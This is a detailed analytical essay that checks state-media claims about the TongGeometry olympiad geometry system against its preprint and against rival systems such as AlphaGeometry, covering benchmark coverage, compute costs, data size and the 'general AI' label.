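GeoGen, which Bak described in a 2020 thesis, proposes theorems but doesn't prove them. Zhang and colleagues call it the only known program besides TongGeometry that can automatically propose olympiad geometry theorems. Like TongGeometry, it starts with a blank canvas and adds elements. It then measures the figure to check whether a suspected fact holds. Zhang and colleagues describe it as a "theorem guesser" because it cannot add the auxiliary constructions that a rigorous proof needs, so people must do most of the proving.

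One set of coordinates for the 13-14-15 triangle was enough to refute the claim that AI and DI are equally long. The same calculation put I on the line AD, but that is only a reason to suspect that A, I and D are always collinear. A program can repeat the measurement on a thousand triangles, which would give strong evidence but not a proof. TongGeometry also supplies the proof, which is an advance over GeoGen.

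AlphaGeometry is stronger evidence against the claim. Its training theorems came from a generator that draws random figures, deduces facts about them and traces each fact back to the objects it depends on. If the proof needs an object that the statement doesn't, the generator marks it as an auxiliary construction. TongGeometry's comparison of two sequences uses the same basic idea, and the preprint describes AlphaGeometry's data-driven method as "similar to ours". A year before the preprint, AlphaGeometry's developers thus had a system that produced new theorems with proofs and also solved olympiad problems.

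The AlphaGeometry team used its generated theorems only as training material. It did not try to pick out those that would make good contest problems or submit any to a contest. TongGeometry added a more systematic search, a preference for symmetry, rubrics for judging suitability and a test with real contest organisers. The TongGeometry paper also argues that AlphaGeometry's generator leaves much of olympiad geometry unexplored.

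The combination of proving and discovering is older still. The preprint cites a 2000 paper by Chou, Gao and Zhang whose title refers to "automated geometry theorem proving and discovering" with a deductive database. Any program that derives every fact it can about a figure will sometimes find one its user did not expect. The difficulty has always been telling which of those facts are worth a student's time.

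TongGeometry may well be the first system to propose olympiad-style problems to contests, prove them with its own auxiliary constructions and also solve problems by other authors. Yang's opening sentence describes a broader achievement. The preprint says that "few" computational methods had managed to propose problems autonomously and verify them rigorously, which implies that some already had.

Yang also claimed that AI-made problems had never before entered a high-level human contest. This claim rests on the single Beijing problem and does not appear in the preprint. GeoGen, which was built to generate olympiad problems, had been available for four years by then, so Yang would have needed to check whether a contest had already used one of its problems. His short article does not mention GeoGen.

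## Solving problems: what "all IMO geometry" covers

Xinhua reported, in the copy on China Daily's site, that TongGeometry can solve "all International Mathematical Olympiad geometry problems from 2000 onward". Yang wrote that it can solve every hard olympiad geometry problem from a period of nearly 25 years. Both claims rest on a perfect score on IMO-AG-30, whose 30 entries represent at most 29 of the 43 geometry problems the IMO posed between 2000 and 2024. The score is strong, but it applies only to problems that a formal language can express and that a person has already translated.

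### Translating the problem

Before TongGeometry can work on a contest problem, someone has to rewrite it in the system's domain-specific language, a restricted formal language of drawing steps such as taking a midpoint or intersecting two lines. But contest authors often define a point by a condition it must meet and leave the solver to work out how to draw it.

Problem 4 of the 2024 IMO does this twice. It starts from a triangle ABC with incentre I. X is the point on BC, other than C, for which the line through X parallel to AC touches the incircle. Y is the point on BC, other than B, for which the line through Y parallel to AB touches the incircle. The line AI meets the circle through A, B and C again at P, and K and L are the midpoints of AC and AB. Contestants had to prove that the angles KIL and YPX add up to 180 degrees.

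To construct X, one can drop a perpendicular from I to AC, meeting AC at E, and extend EI beyond I by its own length to e, on the far side of the incircle. The line through e parallel to AC is the required tangent, and it meets BC at X. TongGeometry's proofs in the preprint take E, e and a matching pair, F and f, as given. The contest problem names none of these four points, so the translator presumably added them.

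The goal changed form too. The proofs conclude that angle KIL equals angle XPY, treating angles as having a direction and ignoring multiples of 180 degrees. This is the contest's claim in another notation, but one has to look at the diagram to see that the ordinary angles add up to 180 degrees rather than being equal.

Here the translation revealed little about the solution. Translating problems can be hard, though. In *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025) call the need for manual translation a major weakness of AlphaGeometry and similar systems. They argue that translating a problem takes background knowledge and problem-solving skill. When Duan and colleagues used the language model GPT-4o to translate contest problems for their solver, fewer than a fifth were translated automatically and passed a numerical check,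 and people had to revise the rest by hand.

A translation can also alter what a solver has to prove. In Problem 1 of the 2004 IMO, which belongs to IMO-AG-30, a point must lie between B and C. Trinh and colleagues acknowledge that AlphaGeometry's solution proves only that the point is on the line BC. The program still received credit for the problem, but a contestant who left out that step might have lost a mark.

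### The search for a missing point

Once the problem is in the formal language, TongGeometry runs its deductive database. If the goal is among the facts it derives, the problem is solved. Otherwise, the program looks for an auxiliary construction using two small language models.

1. The policy model takes the figure and the goal as input and samples 256 candidate constructions.
2. The value model estimates how many steps would remain after each candidate.
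3. The program draws the 64 candidates with the best estimates and runs the deductive database on each enlarged figure.
4. If the goal turns up in one of them, the program writes out the proof. Otherwise it starts another round from the enlarged figures.

TongGeometry's use of a policy model and a value model comes from Go programs, in which a policy network proposes moves and a value network evaluates the resulting positions. Both of TongGeometry's models learn from the generated problems, whose stored constructions show the right next step and the number of steps left.

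The value model is useful because the rule engine is the slow part of the loop. Running the engine on all 256 candidates instead of 64 would take four times as many runs, and the difference grows with every round. AlphaGeometry has no separate value model and ranks candidates by the probability its language model assigns them. That probability measures how typical a construction is of the training data, which is only a rough guide to whether the construction brings the proof closer.

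The rule engine filters out the models' bad guesses, but it is a program and can contain mistakes. Duan and colleagues found an error in AlphaGeometry's published proof of Problem 1 of the 2020 IMO, where one step assumes without proof that three points lie on one line. They concluded that people still need to check such proofs by hand. In their preprint, TongGeometry's developers thank Xianbang Wang, a gold medallist at the 2024 IMO, for assessing generated proofs.

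### The extra point in Problem 4

TongGeometry and the official solution both add the same point Z, the mirror image of A on the other side of I.

1. A half-turn about I maps the incircle onto itself. It carries AC to the parallel tangent through X, and AB to the parallel tangent through Y. Since A lies on both AC and AB, Z lies on both of those tangents.
2. I is the midpoint of AZ and K is the midpoint of AC, so IK is parallel to ZC. In the same way, IL is parallel to ZB. Angle KIL therefore equals angle CZB.
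3. ZX is parallel to AC, so angle ZXC equals angle ACB, which equals angle APB because both stand on the same arc. This puts B, P, Z and X on one circle. The same reasoning puts C, P, Z and Y on another.
4. In these two circles, angle ZPX equals angle ZBC and angle YPZ equals angle ZCB. Angle YPX is the sum of the two.
5. The angles CZB, ZBC and ZCB are the three angles of a triangle, so KIL and YPX add up to 180 degrees.

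For example, in the triangle with AB = 13, AC = 14 and BC = 15, the two angles are about 133.8 and 46.2 degrees.

The preprint includes two machine proofs, which construct Z differently. In one, the program extends AI by its own length and then makes 33 numbered deductions. In the other, it intersects the two tangents, the lines Xe and Yf, and needs 46 deductions, partly because it then has to prove that I is the midpoint of AZ. Both proofs use the two circles from step 3. A student could follow either proof, although much of their length is detail that a person would skip.

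In this example, the search worked as intended on a fairly easy problem. Duan and colleagues give Problem 4 a difficulty of 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 7, based on ratings by users of a Chinese app for olympiad mathematics. Their own solver, which has no neural network, solved it in less than 20 seconds.

Problem 2 of the 2025 IMO, which is newer than the preprint, is rated 3.2 on the same scale. TongGeometry solved it using only the deductive database, without any auxiliary point. The result is therefore no evidence about the policy and value models, the parts of the system where contamination by known problems would be a concern.

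### Scores with and without the models

Zhang and colleagues tested the system on two sets of problems, IMO-AG-30 and MO-TG-225, and switched the models on one at a time. MO-TG-225 is a collection of 225 olympiad geometry problems that they made themselves.

| Setting | IMO-AG-30 | MO-TG-225 |
|---|---|---|
| Deductive database alone | 18 of 30 | 101 of 225 |
| With the policy model | 28 of 30 | 177 of 225 |
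| With the policy and value models | 30 of 30 | 183 of 225 |

The rules alone solve three fifths of IMO-AG-30, so only 12 of its 30 entries test whether the system can find a useful construction. It passed on all 12. On MO-TG-225, the rules left 124 problems unsolved, and the two models together solved 82 of those, or about two thirds. The larger set gives a better idea of what the learned part of TongGeometry can do, because it contains ten times as many problems on which that part matters. (Some of the 42 that remained may need a theorem that the rules lack, and not a new point.)

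Most of the improvement comes from the policy model. The paper reports that the value model adds 7.1% on IMO-AG-30, but this is a rise from 28 problems solved to 30. Since the policy model samples its candidates at random, two problems could easily be luck. If chance alone decided them, both would favor the value model one time in four. On MO-TG-225, the value model added six problems, a gain of 3.4% calculated the same way. The value model probably helps, but by less than the 7.1% figure suggests.

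### Which problems "all" leaves out

Zhang and colleagues write in their journal abstract that TongGeometry solved all IMO geometry problems "in the IMO-AG-30 benchmark". Without that phrase, the sentence is very close to Xinhua's. A reporter who didn't know that the benchmark is only a selection of problems might have taken the phrase for a technical detail.

Trinh and colleagues had selected only the problems they could express in the language of their own program, AlphaGeometry. These made up about 75% of the non-combinatorial geometry problems. The selection excluded geometric inequalities and combinatorial geometry, which deals with counting or arranging points and lines.

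The set's 30 entries also cover at most 29 contest problems, because the translators split one problem in two. *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* (Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) refers to the second half as "2008 P1B".

TongGeometry's own language covers somewhat more, but not all IMO geometry. Zhang and colleagues count 43 geometry problems from 2000 to 2024. They set five aside as a different kind of problem, and can express 33 of the other 38. Even with better search, the system could solve at most those 33, or 77% of the 43, unless its language were extended.

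Leaving out the five problems of another kind raises the share to 33 of 38, or 87%. Chervonyi and colleagues report a similar 88% for AlphaGeometry 2's language, but their total includes every type of geometry problem. They count 45 geometry problems for the same years, which become 50 after translation, and the language can express 44 of those. The other six involve inequalities or a variable number of points. Even the total number of IMO geometry problems depends on what counts as geometry, which is another reason to distrust the word "all".

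Yang's claim is broader than Xinhua's. His term, 奥数, covers mathematics olympiads in general, and national and regional contests produce many more geometry problems each year than the IMO does. The system failed to solve 42 of the olympiad geometry problems in MO-TG-225. Yang's statement could be true only if all 42 predate the 25 years he refers to and the system has also solved the many problems from that period on which nobody has tested it.

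### How demanding the two test sets are

IMO-AG-30 is fairly easy for olympiad geometry. Duan and colleagues give its problems an average difficulty of 2.85 on a scale from 1 to 7, and note that with only 30 problems, scores can vary a good deal by chance. They built a harder set of 409 problems with an average difficulty of 3.47. Their solver proves 28 of the 30 IMO problems but only 70% of the 409, and 2 of the 22 hardest. A solver can therefore score nearly perfectly on IMO-AG-30 and still fail most of the hardest problems. Duan and colleagues did not test TongGeometry on the new set, and said in December 2025 that the system's technical details were still unavailable.

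Human contestants' marks also suggest that the selection favoured easier problems. Gold medallists average 25.9 on the 30 entries in IMO-AG-30 and 40.9 on the 50 entries that Chervonyi and colleagues use for all IMO geometry from 2000 to 2024. If the 50 include the 30, gold medallists earned about 86% of the marks on the 30 and 75% on the other 20, while bronze medallists earned 64% and 39%.

Problem 6, the last on the exam, is usually one of the hardest. AlphaGeometry 2 solved every problem in IMO-AG-30 but failed on Problem 6 in both 2018 and 2023, so neither can be in the set. According to Chervonyi and colleagues, both call for advanced techniques such as inversion, a transformation that turns certain circles into lines.

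MO-TG-225 is larger and more varied, but it may not be an independent test, because it comes from the same pool of 196 olympiad problems that guided the generation of training data. If the translators got 225 problems from that pool by splitting some questions, as they did with the 2008 IMO problem, the results are also not independent of one another, because a solver that can handle one half of a question may well be able to handle the other.

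The shared pool is a more serious concern, because the system practised on problems whose mix of constructions had been matched to the pool. According to the paper, none of the test problems was in the training data, and if so, the models cannot have memorised the answers. But even a student who has never seen an exam has an advantage if their exercises contain midpoints, circles and tangents in the same proportions as the exam, rather than at random. TongGeometry might do somewhat worse than 183 of 225 on a set of problems from elsewhere.

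Chervonyi and colleagues train AlphaGeometry 2 only on random figures, which they argue removes the risk of contamination. They contrast this with TongGeometry, which they say relies on existing human problems to guide and filter its data. As competitors, they have an interest in this contrast, but their description agrees with the TongGeometry paper. However, a generator that produces billions of random problems will sometimes produce a known one. Trinh and colleagues found nearly 20 problems from a test set of 231 among AlphaGeometry's random training data, though none from IMO-AG-30. Developers therefore have to search the training data for the test problems whichever method they use.

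### Problems that need several new points

TongGeometry scored 30 out of 30, but the preprint reports that its models still have trouble with a series of constructions that depend on one another, and fail on problems that require several new points. The preprint suggests that the cause may be a shortage of examples, because the number of training problems falls, perhaps exponentially, as the number of constructions rises.

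AlphaGeometry's training data had the same shortage. Trinh and colleagues report that only 9% of the proofs contained any auxiliary construction, and that the longest, at 247 steps, contained just two. For Problem 3 of the 2015 IMO, the system had to add three constructions.

The risk of failure also grows with each point that has to be added. Suppose the program's candidates include the right construction nine times out of ten. A problem with one missing point is then within reach 90% of the time. With four missing points, each useful only in combination with the others, the figure falls to about 66%, and in practice the later points are harder to guess than the first. The value model should help, since it can favour a construction that gives no immediate result but shortens the rest of the proof. But it has to learn this from examples of long proofs, which are scarce.

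The second limitation in the preprint concerns translation. TongGeometry's language builds a figure step by step in a fixed order, while human authors like to hide a simple construction behind a condition. Chervonyi and colleagues give the example of a triangle whose incentre I is twice as far from A as from B. This condition is easy to state, but no general recipe exists for drawing such a triangle one point at a time. When a contest problem hides its construction in this way, part of the difficulty is working out how to draw the figure, and with TongGeometry the human translator does that part.

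### The average gold medallist

The human average of 25.9 is an estimate by Trinh and colleagues, and no one has sat the 30 problems as an exam. To compare people with programs, they divided each contestant's points on a problem by seven, the maximum, so four points counted as solving 0.57 of it. They then added up the averages for all 30 problems. A total of 25.9 means that gold medallists earned, on average, about six of the seven points per problem.

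This method partly disadvantages the programs. A program gets one or zero for each problem, with no credit for a partial proof. The medallists also won their medals partly through high marks on these same problems, so they would probably have a lower average on a new set. But the method also favours the programs in other ways. Contestants have four and a half hours for three problems, often only one of them in geometry, and must interpret the questions themselves. TongGeometry received each problem separately and already translated. Trinh and colleagues call the result "only an approximate comparison".

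TongGeometry was not the first to score above 25.9 either. In April 2024, eight months before the preprint, Sinha and colleagues reached 27 by combining AlphaGeometry's results with those of Wu's method, an algebraic technique from the 1970s. They described this as the first AI method to outperform an IMO gold medallist. TongGeometry did score higher, and it is a single system rather than a combination of two existing programs. Chervonyi and colleagues objected that the 30 problems are only a subset of IMO geometry, which applies equally to TongGeometry.

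Gold medallists could well outperform TongGeometry on the full range of IMO geometry. They average 40.9 out of 50 on the fuller set, or 82%. If TongGeometry solved every problem its language can express, it would reach 33 of 43, or 77%. The two groups of researchers count problems differently, so the five-point gap is rough, but it is a good reason for the TongGeometry team to say, as quoted in the South China Morning Post, that they do not claim to surpass an average gold medallist "in geometry generally".

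## Small data and one graphics card: what it costs to build and run

The state reports compared the two systems by the resources they need as well as by score. According to the Xinhua text on China Daily's site, AlphaGeometry depends on "large-scale synthetic datasets" and "massive computing clusters", while TongGeometry needs only one consumer graphics card. This confuses building a system, which is what the datasets are for, with running it, which is what the graphics card is for. Both teams built their systems on large clusters, using almost the same amount of computing. TongGeometry needs much less computing power to run, but not because it learned from less data.

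### The search for training problems

Both systems learn from computer-generated problems, which take a lot of computing to produce. Zhang and colleagues ran TongGeometry's search on 10,368 processor cores for 30 days, or about 7.5 million core-hours (a core-hour is one core working for one hour). Trinh and colleagues generated AlphaGeometry's examples with 100,000 processor workers in 72 hours, or 7.2 million worker-hours. The two totals are within 4% of each other, though a worker may not be exactly one core and some cores are faster than others. The match is deliberate, since the TongGeometry preprint describes its search as "within the same computational budget" as AlphaGeometry's.

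AlphaGeometry's cluster was about ten times larger than TongGeometry's and ran for a tenth of the time. At an illustrative price of two US cents per core-hour, each search would cost about $150,000. The desktop computer on which TongGeometry solves olympiad problems would need almost 27 years to repeat TongGeometry's search. According to the preprint's abstract, "the full capabilities of the system" are available on a consumer-grade machine. That is true for solving problems, but not realistically for generating billions of them.

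With the same computing budget as AlphaGeometry, TongGeometry's search produced 6.7 billion problems that need an auxiliary construction, 4.1 billion of them symmetric. AlphaGeometry's generator produced 100 million different theorems, of which only 9 million need one. TongGeometry's collection of such problems is therefore more than 700 times as large, although the state reports presented TongGeometry as needing less data than AlphaGeometry.

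The ratio exaggerates the difference, because TongGeometry's problems come from only about 71 million combinations of a figure and its auxiliary constructions. Even if each of AlphaGeometry's 9 million theorems came from a different combination, TongGeometry would still have about eight times as many combinations.

Part of the gain comes from avoiding repetition. AlphaGeometry's generator drew figures at random and produced about 500 million examples, four fifths of which were duplicates. TongGeometry follows a standard drawing order, and about 84% of the paths it explored were unique. (A path is a sequence of drawing steps and not a finished example, so the two percentages are only roughly comparable.)

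To make sure that a proof contained no unnecessary points, AlphaGeometry also removed every subset of the auxiliary points and ran the rule engine again each time. This took a lot of computation, because the number of subsets doubles with every added point. Chervonyi and colleagues replaced this step in AlphaGeometry 2 with one that checks the points one by one. They trained the newer system on about 300 million theorems, half of them with auxiliary points. TongGeometry's collection is still about 45 times as large as the roughly 150 million theorems with auxiliary points.

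### Training the language models

The team used eight graphics cards to fine-tune TongGeometry's language models on about 10 billion tokens, which are short pieces of text. That is about 1.5 tokens for each of the 6.7 billion problems in the collection, so the training data can include only a small sample of them. If each training example takes 100 tokens, the sample is 100 million examples, or 1.5% of the total.

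AlphaGeometry's training set may have been about the same size as TongGeometry's. It contained 100 million examples, more than 90% of them shorter than 200 tokens, so the total was probably 10 to 20 billion tokens. The comparison is rough because the two systems divide text into tokens differently, but it doesn't support the idea that one learned from big data and the other from small data.

Trinh and colleagues trained their model from scratch on 16 of Google's TPU chips. It has 151 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, which is tiny by current standards. TongGeometry's developers started from an existing language model, so the figure of eight graphics cards leaves out the computing used to train that original model.

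| | TongGeometry | AlphaGeometry |
|---|---|---|
| Search for training problems | 10,368 cores for 30 days | 100,000 workers for 3 days |
| Total computing for the search | About 7.5 million core-hours | 7.2 million worker-hours |
| Generated problems with an auxiliary construction | 6.7 billion | 9 million |
| Human problems that guided the search | 196 | None |
| Hardware for training | Eight graphics cards | 16 TPU chips |
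| Hardware for solving | 32 cores, one RTX 4090 | 246 cores, four V100s |
| Time per problem on IMO-AG-30 | At most 38 minutes, measured | Under 90 minutes, calculated |

### "Less than half the time"

Once the models are trained, TongGeometry needs only a powerful desktop computer. Zhang and colleagues used an Intel Core i9-13900KF processor and one Nvidia RTX 4090 gaming graphics card. They list 32 processor cores, but the chip has 24 cores that can run 32 tasks at once. None of the 30 problems took more than 38 minutes.

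The Star reported that the system took "less than half the time" of its competitors, which must refer to 38 minutes for TongGeometry against 90 for AlphaGeometry. The 90 minutes is a time limit, not a measured running time. An IMO contestant has four and a half hours for three problems, or 90 minutes each, and Trinh and colleagues wanted to know what hardware would keep their system within that limit.

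Trinh and colleagues tested AlphaGeometry with four graphics cards for each problem and a pool of 10,000 processor workers shared across all 30 problems. They recorded how long the rule engine took and how fast the language model ran, then calculated how many processors each problem would need on its own to finish in time. The 246 cores and four V100 cards in the TongGeometry paper evidently come from this calculation. Trinh and colleagues also gave a rival method 250 workers for an hour and a half to match the computing AlphaGeometry used.

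The calculation therefore started from the 90 minutes. If Trinh and colleagues had allowed the full four and a half hours for one problem, AlphaGeometry would have needed roughly a third as many cores, and a reporter could have written that TongGeometry took a seventh of the time. With twice the hardware, AlphaGeometry might have finished in about 45 minutes, and the difference between the two systems' times would have looked small.

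Multiplying the number of cores by the time gives a fairer comparison. TongGeometry used at most about 20 core-hours on a problem, while AlphaGeometry would need up to 369, or 18 times as many. TongGeometry also used one graphics card for at most 38 minutes, while AlphaGeometry would need up to six card-hours. Newer chips account for some of the difference, since the V100 dates from 2017 and the RTX 4090 from 2022. But TongGeometry's 38-minute maximum also covers the five problems that AlphaGeometry failed to solve.

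The hardware advantage is larger than "less than half the time" suggests. It matters in practice because a school or a keen student can buy a gaming computer but is unlikely to have four data-centre cards and 246 cores.

"Massive computing clusters" nevertheless overstates what AlphaGeometry requires. The system normally keeps up to 512 lines of search open at once. When Trinh and colleagues cut this to eight, less than 2% of the usual number, it still solved 21 problems, down from 25. A search that small should fit on a desktop computer.

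### Scoring candidates before checking them

TongGeometry also saves compute by using its value model to cut each round's 256 candidates to 64 before the rule engine runs. The scoring takes little compute, since each candidate is a short piece of text and a graphics card can score many at once.

Suppose one run of the engine takes 40 seconds and the computer can do 32 runs at once. Checking 64 candidates then takes two batches, or 80 seconds, while checking all 256 takes eight batches, or 320 seconds. Leaving aside the time the language models need, the program could complete 28 rounds in 38 minutes if it checked the 64 selected candidates in each round, but only seven if it checked all 256.

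A poor estimate can eliminate the one construction that would have solved the problem, but in the tests the selection did more good than harm. Zhang and colleagues credit the value model with solving the two hardest problems in the set, Problem 6 of the 2000 IMO and Problem 6 of the 2008 IMO, and write that on limited hardware it could "squeeze out the last bit of performance". Without the value model, the system still solved 28 problems on the same computer, so most of the advantage must come from the redesigned rule engine and the policy model.

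### Solvers that need even less

The rule engine has been the easiest part to speed up. Duan and colleagues timed AlphaGeometry's engine at an average of 43 seconds on IMO-AG-30, and their own at less than two seconds on the same machine. On 25 harder IMO problems, Google's engine for AlphaGeometry 2 cut the average from almost 20 minutes to about three and a half seconds.

With an engine that fast, a solver can make many bad guesses and still succeed. Duan and colleagues' program, HAGeo, uses no neural network and no graphics card. It calculates the coordinates of the figure and looks for promising coincidences, such as three lines that meet in one point or a midpoint that lies on a circle. It then adds one of these points, or sometimes a random one, and runs the engine again. HAGeo solved 28 of the 30 problems this way. It appeared in December 2025, a month before Xinhua wrote that TongGeometry's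 efficiency had reached "world-leading levels". TongGeometry solves two more problems, but HAGeo has a strong rival claim to that description because it needs no graphics card or training data.

Other systems have performed well with small training sets. *Euclid-Omni* (2026) generated only 100,000 problems with auxiliary constructions and used them to fine-tune a language model already specialised in mathematics. The resulting system solved 22 of the 30 problems within 90 minutes each. AlphaGeometry solved 21 when Trinh and colleagues trained it on a fifth of its data, about 20 million examples. AlphaGeometry 2 solved 27 of the 50 problems in its larger IMO set, as many as the original AlphaGeometry, after training on only about 200 million tokens, a fiftieth of TongGeometry's amount.

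These systems have different engines and starting models, so comparing their scores does not isolate the effect of data. The scores do suggest that the first few examples help the most and that a good result does not require billions. If TongGeometry kept most of its score after training on 100,000 of its problems, its developers would have a much stronger case for saying it needs only "small data".

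### The slogan and its two meanings of "data"

Yixin Zhu told Xinhua that TongGeometry realises the "small data, big task" paradigm and that its approach "does not depend on massive labeled data". The slogan is older than the system. In *Dark, Beyond Deep*, Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2020) called for "small data for big tasks", meaning a single AI system that uses common sense to solve a wide range of tasks after little training. They contrasted this with "big data for small tasks", in which developers train a system on massive amounts of data for one narrow job. Yixin Zhu was the first author, and Chi Zhang and Song-Chun Zhu were co-authors.

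One of their examples is a person making tea. The person uses the same eyes to find the kettle, guide a hand to it and check the cup, and doesn't need thousands of labelled pictures of kettles to learn this. They argue that this is possible because people understand what objects are for, how objects behave and what other people want.

Song-Chun Zhu has since used the slogan to criticize large language models. According to *'I have to do it'*, a profile on the Vietnamese news site VnExpress, he says that systems like ChatGPT follow a "big data, small task" approach, whereas real intelligence reasons towards a goal from minimal inputs. He compares AGI to a crow and current language models to a parrot, a comparison BIGAI also quotes on its website.

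*Song-Chun Zhu* (Yuan, 2025) summarises an interview that Zhu gave to a state-run financial outlet in January 2025, a month after the TongGeometry preprint. He complained of an American narrative in which data, computing power and chips are barriers that other countries cannot overcome, and recommended "small data, big tasks" as the right direction for China. A Chinese program that beats Google's with little data and one graphics card would be an ideal example, which may be why the state reports emphasised the hardware so heavily.

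The best argument for applying the slogan to TongGeometry is that people supplied very little of what it learned from. The search used 196 human-written problems, and only for statistics about which constructions are common. The models learned from no human-written proofs. Many olympiad contestants will have worked through more than 196 geometry problems, with solutions to study. Yixin Zhu's statement is correct if "labeled data" means examples that people have marked with the right answer.

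By that standard, however, AlphaGeometry is even better, because Trinh and colleagues used no human problems to generate its training data. Their paper's title includes the phrase "without human demonstrations". The state reports counted AlphaGeometry's machine-made examples as data but left out TongGeometry's. Either counting or ignoring such examples is reasonable, but the same rule has to apply to both systems.

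TongGeometry is a big-data system if machine-made examples count. Each of its 6.7 billion problems comes with the missing construction, which is the label the policy model learns to predict. The task is also small in the 2020 paper's sense, since the system does only plane geometry. Its design is closer to the "big data for small tasks" that Yixin Zhu and his co-authors criticised than to the example of the person making tea.

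This kind of training is possible in geometry because a program can check every fact by fixed rules, so producing labelled examples takes only computing time. No such checker exists for household tasks like making tea, so a system for those tasks could not produce its own training data in the same way.

TongGeometry better supports another of Song-Chun Zhu's arguments. In the 2025 interview, he objected to the belief that computing power alone decides progress in AI, because better algorithms matter too. His team's search had just used about as much computing as Google's and found at least eight times as many distinct combinations of figures and auxiliary constructions.

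## The claim that it is general AI

Yang and Xinhua both introduced TongGeometry as a general AI system. The Chinese term, 通用人工智能, can mean software with many uses, or a machine that matches people at most mental work. Translators and policy analysts disagree about which sense Chinese writers usually intend, but TongGeometry fits neither, because it does only plane geometry. In the same news reports, Yixin Zhu argues that the method behind the system is a route towards general AI, a claim that is easier to defend.

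### One Chinese term, several English ones

通用 (*tōngyòng*) means "general" or "in common use", and 人工智能 means "artificial intelligence". In English, "artificial general intelligence" sounds like an artificial copy of human general intelligence, while "general-purpose artificial intelligence" sounds like a tool with many uses. The Chinese word order is closer to "general-purpose artificial intelligence".

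The CSET translator of Yuan's article about Song-Chun Zhu accepted both versions but chose "general purpose AI", reasoning that Chinese writers usually mean broadly capable AI rather than AI that resembles human cognition. Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2022) had reached a similar view in *China's Advanced AI Research*, after examining hundreds of Chinese documents. They found that the term covers AI that might equal, fall short of or exceed human intelligence. They kept the Chinese word order in English to avoid the assumption that a general AI must think like a person.

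Two of them, Hannas and Chang, later took a different position. In an interview with Kuo, in *Chinese Artificial General Intelligence*, they said that Chinese writers use the two terms interchangeably and often put "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese, as Yang did once. They trace the Chinese term to the AI researcher Pei Wang, who proposed it for the same concept that his colleague Ben Goertzel was popularising as AGI. Goertzel preferred Wang's word order but feared that people would misread the abbreviation "GAI". The two positions are hard to reconcile as accounts of ordinary usage, although a term can be a synonym for AGI in a laboratory and mean something looser in a city's industrial plan.

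Official documents do use the term loosely. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, called for attention to the development of 通用人工智能. *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* (Heide) lists three English translations that depend on context, and cites a definition from the state-run *Economic Daily* of an AI system with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability". A month later the Beijing city government counted the chatbot technology of 2023 as general AI when it called for work on "large models and other general artificial intelligence technology systems" (translated by Hannas, Chang and colleagues in *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*, 2025).

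Regional governments went further by holding general AI competitions. According to *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, published by the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, one in Inner Mongolia drew more than 120 companies in December 2023, and another in Anhui province attracted over 300 project teams and offered large subsidies to some winners that settled there. The foundation keeps "General Artificial Intelligence" in the competitions' names but usually translates the term as AGI, and it treats such events as signs of a serious national effort to build AGI. However, it is unlikely that all 300 teams in Anhui were building machines with human-level intelligence, and the competitions gave applicants a financial reason to describe their projects as general AI.

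The 15th Five-Year Plan, which the government presented in March 2026, produced the same disagreement. It contains a short clause about exploring development paths for 通用人工智能. Xinhua's *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026) translated the term as "artificial general intelligence". In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), the analyst Paul Triolo did the same, but the writer Johanna Costigan translated it as "general-purpose AI" and contrasted it with American definitions that stress human-like intelligence.

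Even the history of the term depends on the translation. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. In an online forum thread, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, a commenter responded to a similar claim by saying that the phrase had been in Chinese AI plans since 2017. The 2017 plan does contain the characters 通用人工智能, in a passage that the Jamestown Foundation quotes: 数据驱动的通用人工智能数学模型与理论. This can mean "mathematical models of general AI" or "general mathematical models of AI", and only the first reading is about AGI.

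Both translations are wrong for TongGeometry, but "AGI" is the bigger exaggeration because it implies that the program has something like a human mind. "General-purpose AI" implies only that it has many uses.

### What BIGAI means by general AI

BIGAI itself prefers the ambitious English term, AGI. In a brochure posted in July 2026 on the World Robot Conference's website, BIGAI says AGI is the international academic name for 通用人工智能. The institute's logo builds part of the character 通 from the letters A, G and I. The I also represents Nüwa, the goddess who created humans in Chinese myth.

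Song-Chun Zhu, the institute's director, nevertheless uses "AGI" for systems that fall far short of an adult's abilities. In a 2025 conference talk, summarised in ICLR's *Framework, Prototype, Definition and Benchmark*, he described an intelligent agent as a combination of a cognitive architecture (C), a set of functions for its skills (U) and a set of functions for its values (V). The values give the agent desires and goals, from which it makes its own plans. Zhu then defined AGI systems as points in the space of all possible combinations of C, U and V. By this definition, a weak system can count as AGI if it has the right parts.

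BIGAI's example is Tong Tong, the simulated child. In the CGTN interview that Geopolitechs transcribed, Zhu said the character began in a single room with toys on a table. The developers then added an apartment, parents and grandparents, a younger brother, a kindergarten and eventually a town. They wanted Tong Tong to choose tasks without instructions, for example by noticing that someone needs help.

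BIGAI showed the character Tong Tong at an exhibition in Beijing in late January 2024, two years before the TongGeometry coverage. The first reports were enthusiastic, including those outside the state media. The Star's *Award-winning AI scientist who left US for China* (2024) opened with "Science fiction has now become reality". That April, *Say hi to Tong Tong, world's first AGI child-image figure* (Yan, 2024) relayed the institute's statement that it had built the character with AGI technology. The organisers of the Zhongguancun Forum, a technology conference in Beijing, named Tong Tong one of the year's ten major achievements. The Beijing Municipal Government (2024) described it as the first embodied "general-purpose artificial intelligence system prototype".

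Xinhua describes TongGeometry as an AGI system without a useful qualification such as "prototype". The word "general" also fits Tong Tong better, because Tong Tong handles many kinds of task at roughly the level of a small child, while TongGeometry handles one kind at the level of a very good olympiad contestant.

The evidence that Tong Tong performs at a child's level comes from BIGAI. Its TongTest rates vision, language, cognition, movement, learning and values on a scale from L1 to L5. In the ICLR summary, Zhu reports that Tong Tong matches a child of three or four, and in its 2026 brochure BIGAI raises this to five or six. BIGAI designed the test, built the test platform and trained Tong Tong, so the rating needs an outside check before anyone can rely on it.

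In the CGTN interview, Zhu complained that most people at companies who talk about AGI use it "as a term for fundraising, to attract public attention". Yet several pages of BIGAI's brochure use the term to promote young companies to investors. One company plans the world's first chip designed for AGI and has raised nearly 100 million yuan. Another is seeking 30 million yuan for robot faces, under a slogan about AGI entering the real world.

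### How the word reached a geometry program

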